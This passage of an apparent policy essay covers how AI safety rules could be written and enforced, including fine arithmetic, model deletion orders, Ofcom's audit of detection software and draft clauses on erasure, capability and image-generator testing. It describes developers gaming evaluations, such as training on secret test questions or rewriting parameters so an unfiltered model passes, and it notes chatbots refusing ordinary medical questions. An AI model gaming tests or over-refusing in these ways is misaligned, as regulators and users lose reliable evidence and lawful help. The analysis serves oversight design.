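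The FTC didn't have to rely on the 53%. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the alleged violation as a claim that was false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time" the company made it. An advertiser without good evidence therefore breaks the law even if its number later turns out to be right. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the agency approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from claiming that its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

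AI regulators could use the same approach, because proving that a developer lacks evidence is much easier than proving that its model fails too often. But advertising law applies only to companies that make claims, and a developer that publishes no failure rate has nothing to substantiate. A safety rule therefore has to require developers to publish a failure rate and to have evidence for it.

### How large a fine has to be

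If a developer saves €10 million by cheating on a test and has a one in five chance of getting caught, a fine of €50 million only cancels out the expected gain:

0.2 × €50 million = €10 million.

If a developer saves €10 million a year by cheating and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed €50 million to make one year of cheating unprofitable on average. If the cheating lasts three years and the overall chance of getting caught is still one in five, the fine must exceed €150 million. If audits raise the chance to one in two, a fine above €20 million is enough for one year of cheating.

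This assumes that authorities never fine an honest developer by mistake. If *q* is the chance of a fine for a developer that cheats, *w* the chance for one that complies, *F* the fine and *G* the gain from cheating, then cheating is unprofitable only if

(*q* − *w*) · *F* > *G*.

With *q* at 20% and *w* at 5%, the fine must exceed about €67 million, because honest developers can now be fined too. An honest developer's expected fine would be more than €3 million. Regulators should need stronger evidence of a violation to impose larger fines.

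Legal maximums can rule out a fine large enough to deter violations. For most violations, the AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so only a company with a turnover of about €1.7 billion or more could be fined €50 million. If the maximum is €15 million, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed two in three to deter a company from saving €10 million by breaking the rules. For small and mid-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million for these violations, which couldn't deter it from saving €10 million even if it were certain to get caught.

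The AI Office can also recover the cost of its investigation from a company that broke the rules, and it must publish its decisions with the company's name. If a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. These penalties work well against obstruction, which is easy to observe, but they don't make hidden cheating like Volkswagen's easier to find.

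Before finding a violation, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the case file, apart from confidential information and internal documents. A company may therefore demand to see the secret questions that its model failed. If the AI Office refuses, the company may argue that it can't defend itself, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. If the AI Office agrees, developers can train their models on those questions, so the regulator should budget for a new set after every contested case.

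### Ordering a company to delete a model

A fine alone lets a company keep its model, but a settlement can require the company to delete it. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos and videos.

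An authority can enforce the deletion of a whole model without a statistical test, because it doesn't need to know which photo influenced which parameter. It still has to trace copies and derived models, and it can't recall published parameters.

Deletion is also a blunt penalty, because its cost depends on how much the company spent on the model, not on how much harm the model did. Deletion makes most sense if the company had no right to use the data, since a fine might leave the company with a profit. If the company trained the model lawfully but the model later failed a test, the AI Office can have it withdrawn from the market until a corrected version passes.

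Deleting a model can also destroy evidence. Other people may later want to know whether it had memorised their data, and without the parameters nobody could check. An order could therefore require the developer to give the regulator a sealed copy before deleting its own, and let the regulator keep it until the deadline for claims has passed.

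## What the three precedents imply for the form of an AI rule, with three draft clauses

The rules on de-identification, drug bioequivalence and vehicle emissions show three ways to decide who among lawmakers, regulators and companies sets the limit, who bears the burden of proof and who does the testing.

| | De-identification | Bioequivalence | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | The risk that someone identifies a person in the data | The difference between a generic's average blood levels and the brand's | Nitrogen oxides per kilometre |
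| Threshold | "Very small" (US) or "insignificant" (EU); groups of 50 and 1,000 for Google's search data | 90% confidence interval within 80.00–125.00% | 80 mg/km, multiplied by up to 2.1 in Euro 6 road tests |
| Who set it | Regulators and courts chose the words; the European Commission chose Google's numbers | Drug regulators, on medical advice | Parliament and the Council set the limit; the Commission set the multiplier |
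| Who bears the doubt | The patient under the US list; the data holder under the EU test | The maker | Mostly the public, while the multiplier applied |
| Who tests | The data holder or its expert | The maker, subject to inspection | Makers, authorities and recognised third parties |
| How a company could game it | Remove the listed details and leave other revealing ones | Run small, imprecise studies (under the FDA's early test) | Write software that recognises the test |
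| How it changes | New guidance; a review of Google's rules every two years | New international guidelines and guidance on single products | A new numbered standard every few years |

Only the drug rule consistently counts weak evidence against the company. Drug regulators can insist on this because they have a brand-name product to compare with, and because doctors know roughly how large a difference matters. Privacy regulators face attackers whose methods keep changing, and have mostly written their standards in words instead of numbers. Car regulators had a clear numerical standard, but it gave little protection while manufacturers could predict the test.

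Each AI duty resembles a different precedent. Erasure has the same problem as de-identification, because an attacker may need to find only one person. A model without a dangerous capability can be compared with a reference model, as a generic drug is compared with the brand-name drug. A content rule, like an emission limit, has to work in daily use, after companies have learned the test.

### A number or an adjective

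Lawyers call a precise command a rule and an open one, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care, a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that they differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges whether someone's conduct was reasonable. Rules cost more to write because somebody has to do the research at the start, while standards cost more to follow and apply because every company has to guess what a court will decide.

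On this reasoning, writing a number into the rule is worthwhile when the same question comes up often. Many companies offer image generators, so a single study of how persistently ordinary users try to get prohibited images could replace many separate guesses. Few developers train the most capable models, so a regulator could assess each developer's safeguards separately. But deciding after the event makes sense only if the law can still remedy the harm, which it can't do after a mass poisoning.

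A numerical limit on outcomes also lets developers choose the cheapest way to meet it. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, accepts this advantage in theory but finds little research on how such limits work in practice. These limits differ in how specific the required outcome is, how close it is to the law's goal, how it is measured and who has to prove compliance. They can work badly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor the outcome.

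*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) summarises the dangers. Companies and campaigners still fight over the limits in court. Some companies cheat, as Volkswagen did for seven years. Others meet the limit in whatever way suits them, even if that defeats its purpose. Regulators may also focus on one goal and overlook others. For example, when the United States required medicine containers that children couldn't open, many adults struggled with them too. Some left their aspirin bottles open, which made child poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers.

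A rule that limited only harmful answers would similarly reward a chatbot for refusing ordinary medical questions. A test can also cover too narrow a range of people. American regulators first tested air bags on dummies the size of an average man, and bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. An AI test written only in English could leave people who use other languages poorly protected.

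When a rule sets its standard with an adjective, a company never knows exactly how little it can do and still comply. An adjective can also cover attacks that nobody had thought of when the law was written, as "reasonable and adequate" does in the EU's ban on intimate images. But the standard is uncertain until a court rules, so a cautious developer may block lawful uses and a reckless one may gamble on weak safeguards. Testers also can't work out from an adjective how many trials to run.

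Many fields of regulation have moved towards less specific rules, according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), although scholars disagree about whether labels such as "goal-based" and "management-based" describe the same thing. A legislature can combine general and specific rules by putting a qualitative standard in the law and letting the regulator publish a number that, if met, normally satisfies it. When attackers improve, the regulator can change the number without waiting for new legislation.

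### A process duty

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the best case for regulating how developers work instead of what their models do. They consider uniform performance tests unrealistic because general-purpose AI has so many uses and changes so fast. The outputs of concern may be too numerous to list, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each company to identify its own risks, write a plan, carry it out, check the results and correct what went wrong. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the plan.

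There is some evidence that this works in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower toxic air pollution in American states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food safety plans became mandatory. They add that good results are never guaranteed. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman on a dark Arizona road, and they suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing.

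Their objection to performance tests is weaker for narrow tasks. They accept that AI-assisted brakes should pass the same test as any other brakes. They would also allow specific rules for well-defined risks, such as requiring a chatbot to respond with a crisis hotline when someone asks for self-harm instructions. Testing whether a model reproduces a listed song or undresses a person in a photograph is about as narrow. Testing whether it could help a poisoner is much broader, because nobody can list every question whose answer would help.

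A plan also gives little information about the remaining risk. A company can document every meeting and still release a model that fails once in 50 requests. The duty has to include a test, and the regulator needs enough expertise to recognize a poor one.

### Britain's audit of detection software

Britain's rules on detection software are an example of regulators assessing the evidence without setting an error rate. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a platform to use software that detects terrorism content or child sexual abuse material, but only if the software has been accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. In December 2024 Ofcom asked for views on whether accreditation should involve only an audit of the developer's evidence or the same audit followed by an independent performance test. In May 2026 it recommended the audit alone.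 MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing "for now" on legal, technical and cost grounds.

Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) divides the audit into four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each contains several objectives, and the developer answers questions about each one. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, evidence with notable limitations earns 1, and missing or misleading evidence earns nothing. The software needs 80% of the available points on performance metrics, 40% on every other objective, and 60% on each principle and overall.

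If the objective on performance metrics had five questions, a developer could pass it with full marks on four and nothing on the fifth. Limited evidence on all five would earn only 20%. Developers need thorough documentation to pass, but the objective sets no maximum error rate. They must evaluate the false positive rate (the share of lawful content that the software wrongly flags), and an assessor decides whether the results are good enough. A well-documented rate of 1% might therefore score higher than a badly documented rate of 0.1%.

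Ofcom left out independent testing partly to limit cost and complexity, and partly because of the risk that no software would qualify. If no software is accredited, Ofcom can't order a platform to use any. It regards that outcome as consistent with the Act, since it would probably mean that no applicant's software was accurate enough. The Act therefore prevents Ofcom from requiring scanning when the software's accuracy is in doubt, which protects users from false accusations but gives victims of abuse less protection.

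Some respondents wanted every developer to use the same test data. Ofcom replied in *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to consultation* (2026) that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run such tests honestly. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to tests on data that developers choose themselves, which the audit relies on. Ofcom can still consider independent compatibility testing before it orders a particular platform to use a product. It hasn't yet decided which software updates would require a new accreditation.

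The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) followed in September. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must set up an accreditation process before Ofcom can order any platform to use accredited software.

### Strict liability and bans

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes regulating AI mainly through liability, instead of product safety rules that try to prevent harm in advance. It would divide liability between developers and the companies that deploy their models, according to where the harm came from.

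Strict liability, unlike a pass mark, gives a developer a reason to keep improving after it passes the test and to look for failures too rare for the test to find, because the developer must pay for every forbidden output. This incentive depends on victims discovering what happened, which most victims of a data leak never do, and on the developer being able to pay. If a disaster costs more than the developer is worth, the developer has little reason to worry about the excess.

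*Three Ceilings* (2026) explains that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, leaving most such claims to national law, and that the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software from December 2026. Under the revised directive, a claimant must still show that the product was defective, though a presumption sometimes helps. A court may therefore still have to decide how many failures make a product defective.

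The remaining option is to prohibit a system until someone can test it adequately. Coglianese and Crum liken a complete ban to a roadblock, citing Italy's initial prohibition of ChatGPT. They warn that rigid prohibitions deprive society of useful applications and may fail to prevent the harm they target. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable doesn't stop a model from discriminating by postcode.

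A ban is easiest to defend when the harm is irreversible and the available test can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The regulator can check the second condition by building models known to be non-compliant and running the test on them. If the test catches 59 out of 59, the regulator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such models. If it misses several, the regulator has a good reason to prohibit release until a better test exists. The ban should state this condition so that developers know what would end it.

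### A draft clause on erasure

The three draft clauses below combine these forms. All the numbers in them are illustrative, including the deadlines.

> 1. Within 30 days of a valid request, the provider shall remove the person's records from its training data and exclude them from future training. It may keep a sealed copy for the test in paragraph 3 and shall destroy that copy afterwards.
> 2. Within six months, the provider shall withdraw every model trained on the records or apply an erasure procedure that the regulator has approved. An independent auditor shall certify from the provider's logs that the provider followed the procedure.
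> 3. The auditor shall test a random sample of erased records, one per person, with an approved membership inference attack that flags 1% of comparable records the model was not trained on. The provider passes if the result shows, with 95% confidence, that the attack flags fewer than 2% of erased records. The provider shall choose the sample size before the test.
> 4. The test counts only if the same attack flags at least 10% of planted records that remain in the training data.
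> 5. A pass does not affect any person's rights or claims.

Paragraph 2 regulates the process because an auditor can't tell from a model's parameters whether the developer erased anything. The approved procedure for a large language model would at present have to be some form of retraining, while for a simple statistical model it could be an approximate method with a proof. Paragraph 3 checks the outcome, and its cap of 2% corresponds to a guarantee with ε of about 0.69.

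If the attack flags 10 of 1,000 erased records, the upper confidence bound is about 1.7% and the provider passes, but if it flags 3 of 300, the bound is about 2.6% and the provider fails. The observed rate is 1% in both cases, which is what perfect erasure should produce, but the smaller sample can't rule out a rate above 2%.

| Erased records tested | Most flags that still pass | Chance that perfect erasure passes |
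|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% |

A provider that retrained its model from scratch would therefore still fail about one test in five with 1,000 records, so using 2,000 would be wise. A small company may not receive that many requests in a year, and would object that the clause penalizes it for having few users. The regulator could let it combine several years' requests.

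Much depends on the word "comparable". If the erased records are mostly old hospital letters and the comparison records are recent ones, the attack might flag 1.5% of the erased letters because of their style. Perfect erasure would then pass less than half the time, even with 2,000 records. Before training begins, providers should set aside comparison records from the same sources and years.

Without paragraph 4, a provider could pass the test because the attack was useless. If the attack flagged 1% of records indiscriminately, a provider that had erased nothing would pass the 1,000-record test 79% of the time. The planted records have to resemble real ones, because success at finding strings of random characters is little evidence that an attack can find real letters.

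The clause would miss individual failures. If the model had memorised two of the 1,000 sampled records completely, and the attack flagged both, the provider would still pass about 58% of the time. Calculating the probability that the model completes a passage from each erased document would catch recitation but not subtler traces. The clause also does not cover copies other companies have already downloaded.

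Developers would object most to the cost of retraining every six months. Privacy groups would object to the sealed copy, because the company keeps records it has promised to erase, and to any cap above the 1% that perfect erasure would give. A patient might reasonably ask why her rights should depend on a sample that may not include her, and only paragraph 5 of the clause addresses that concern.

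### A draft clause on capability

> 1. No provider may publish the parameters of a covered model until an accredited tester has compared the model with a reference model. The provider shall train the reference model in the same way, but without the material that the regulator lists.
> 2. The tester shall train both models further on up to 300 million tokens of text that the regulator supplies, using the settings that best restore the capability in each model. The tester may first rewrite the parameters in any form that leaves the model's answers unchanged.
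> 3. Both models shall then answer 2,000 secret questions. The provider passes if the result shows, with 95% confidence, that its model scores less than 5 percentage points above the reference model.
> 4. The provider's model may not score more than 5 points below the reference model on related lawful subjects.
> 5. The provider may not publish its model's parameters if the reference model scores above 60% on the secret questions after the further training.

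Like the drug rule, this clause requires the applicant to prove similarity. Suppose that after the further training the reference model answers 45% of the questions correctly and the provider's model 47%. If the two sets of answers are independent, the upper limit for the difference is 4.6 points with 2,000 questions, and the provider passes. With 1,000 questions the limit would be 5.7 points, and the provider would fail. A provider whose model is truly no better than the reference model has a 94% chance of passing with 2,000 questions and a 73% chance with 1,000.

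The tester should pick the training settings using a separate set of practice questions. Otherwise, the highest score among the many settings tried would partly reflect luck.

The permission to rewrite the parameters matters because a model could otherwise pass even though nobody had removed anything. Rosati and colleagues showed that changing only the form of an unfiltered model's parameters could make it score lower than a filtered model after the same further training. Even with paragraph 2, the tester has to find a form that undoes this effect.

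Paragraph 5 is a ban because equivalence shows only that the provider's model is about as hard to misuse as a clean model that never saw the listed material. If the clean model also becomes dangerous after modest training, passing the equivalence test would not protect anyone.

Multiple-choice questions may also measure the wrong thing. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, distinguishes reliability (getting consistent results under similar conditions) from validity (measuring what the test is supposed to measure). Two thousand questions would give a fairly reliable score, but more questions of the same kind wouldn't show whether the score is valid, that is, whether a high score means that someone could make a toxin in a laboratory.

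An average can also hide a single skill, as China's pass mark for refusals can. The questions might cover 20 toxins, with 100 questions on each. If the provider's model matched the reference model on 19 toxins but answered every question about the last one correctly, it would score 2.75 points higher overall and pass about 41% of the time. A separate limit for each toxin would catch this, but it would require more questions and produce more false fails.

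Developers who publish their models would object most loudly. Training a full-sized reference model could nearly double their costs, while the clause would not apply to companies that keep their parameters private, since they can still filter or withdraw a model. Security experts would object that the clause is too weak, because nothing stops an attacker from using 600 million tokens. The regulator should also write the filter for the reference model, because a provider that filtered carelessly would get a more capable reference model, which would make it easier for the provider's own model to pass.

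### A draft clause on content

> 1. No provider may offer an image generator until an accredited tester has tried 3,000 times in each of five categories to obtain an intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and has obtained none. The categories are plain requests, euphemisms, requests in other languages, altered photographs, and series of edits.
> 2. Twenty independent testers shall then have 40 hours each to try to defeat the safeguards. The provider fails if any of them finds a method that gives an ordinary user at least an even chance of success within 20 attempts.
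> 3. The generator may refuse no more than 5% of 1,000 lawful test requests.
> 4. After release, the provider shall repeat the tests within 14 days if users report more than 15 confirmed failures per million prohibited requests in any month.
> 5. A model that judges the results may not share parameters, training data or a provider with the system it judges.

The testers would use photographs of volunteers who consent to the test, but the system should treat them as people who have not consented. Three thousand attempts without a failure show that the failure rate in a category is below 0.1%. Requiring five separate tests mainly makes it harder for good developers to pass, and does not make the rule five times as safe. A generator that fails once in 10,000 attempts, a tenth of the limit, passes each category 74% of the time and all five 22% of the time.

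Allowing two failures in 6,300 attempts per category would raise that 22% to about 88% without weakening public protection, but the legislature would have to authorise the tolerance.

The adversarial test in paragraph 2 provides weaker evidence than its 800 hours of work might suggest, because the relevant sample is 20 people. If none of them succeeds, up to 14% of similar testers might still do so in the same time, at 95% confidence. Among 10,000 determined users, that would be as many as 1,400 people. The test is still worth having because a success is conclusive, even though a clean result is not.

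The incident limit is meant to catch failures that the tests missed. If users report one failure in 100, a generator with a 0.1% failure rate would produce about ten reports per million prohibited requests, and more than 15 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. If the failure rate were 0.2%, the limit would trigger a retest in 84% of months. But if the provider hid its reporting form and users reported only one failure in 1,000, a 0.2% failure rate would produce about two reports a month, and the provider would almost never have to retest. An auditor should therefore also check a random sample of the service's logs.

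The rule on judges adapts a proposal in *Three Ceilings*, which argues that more checking eventually stops improving results if the checker shares its origins with the system it checks. Two models trained on the same data may have the same blind spots, so a tester that used one to grade the other could miss the same images every time.

This clause would miss any category that nobody listed, such as video or some future editing tool. It would also miss most cases in which images circulate privately, because the people shown never find out and so never report them. It leaves out child sexual abuse material, for which no volunteer can consent and testing needs special legal authority. Paragraph 4 has almost no effect for a model that users can download, because the provider sees neither the requests nor the results.

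Providers would complain that the result of the adversarial test depends on which 20 people the regulator hires. The clause lets a generator refuse up to 5% of lawful requests, and most of those refusals would probably fall on artists who work with nudity, unless the test counted their requests separately. Victims' groups would object to the limit on prohibited images, because a system that meets it could still produce up to 1,000 of them for every million attempts.
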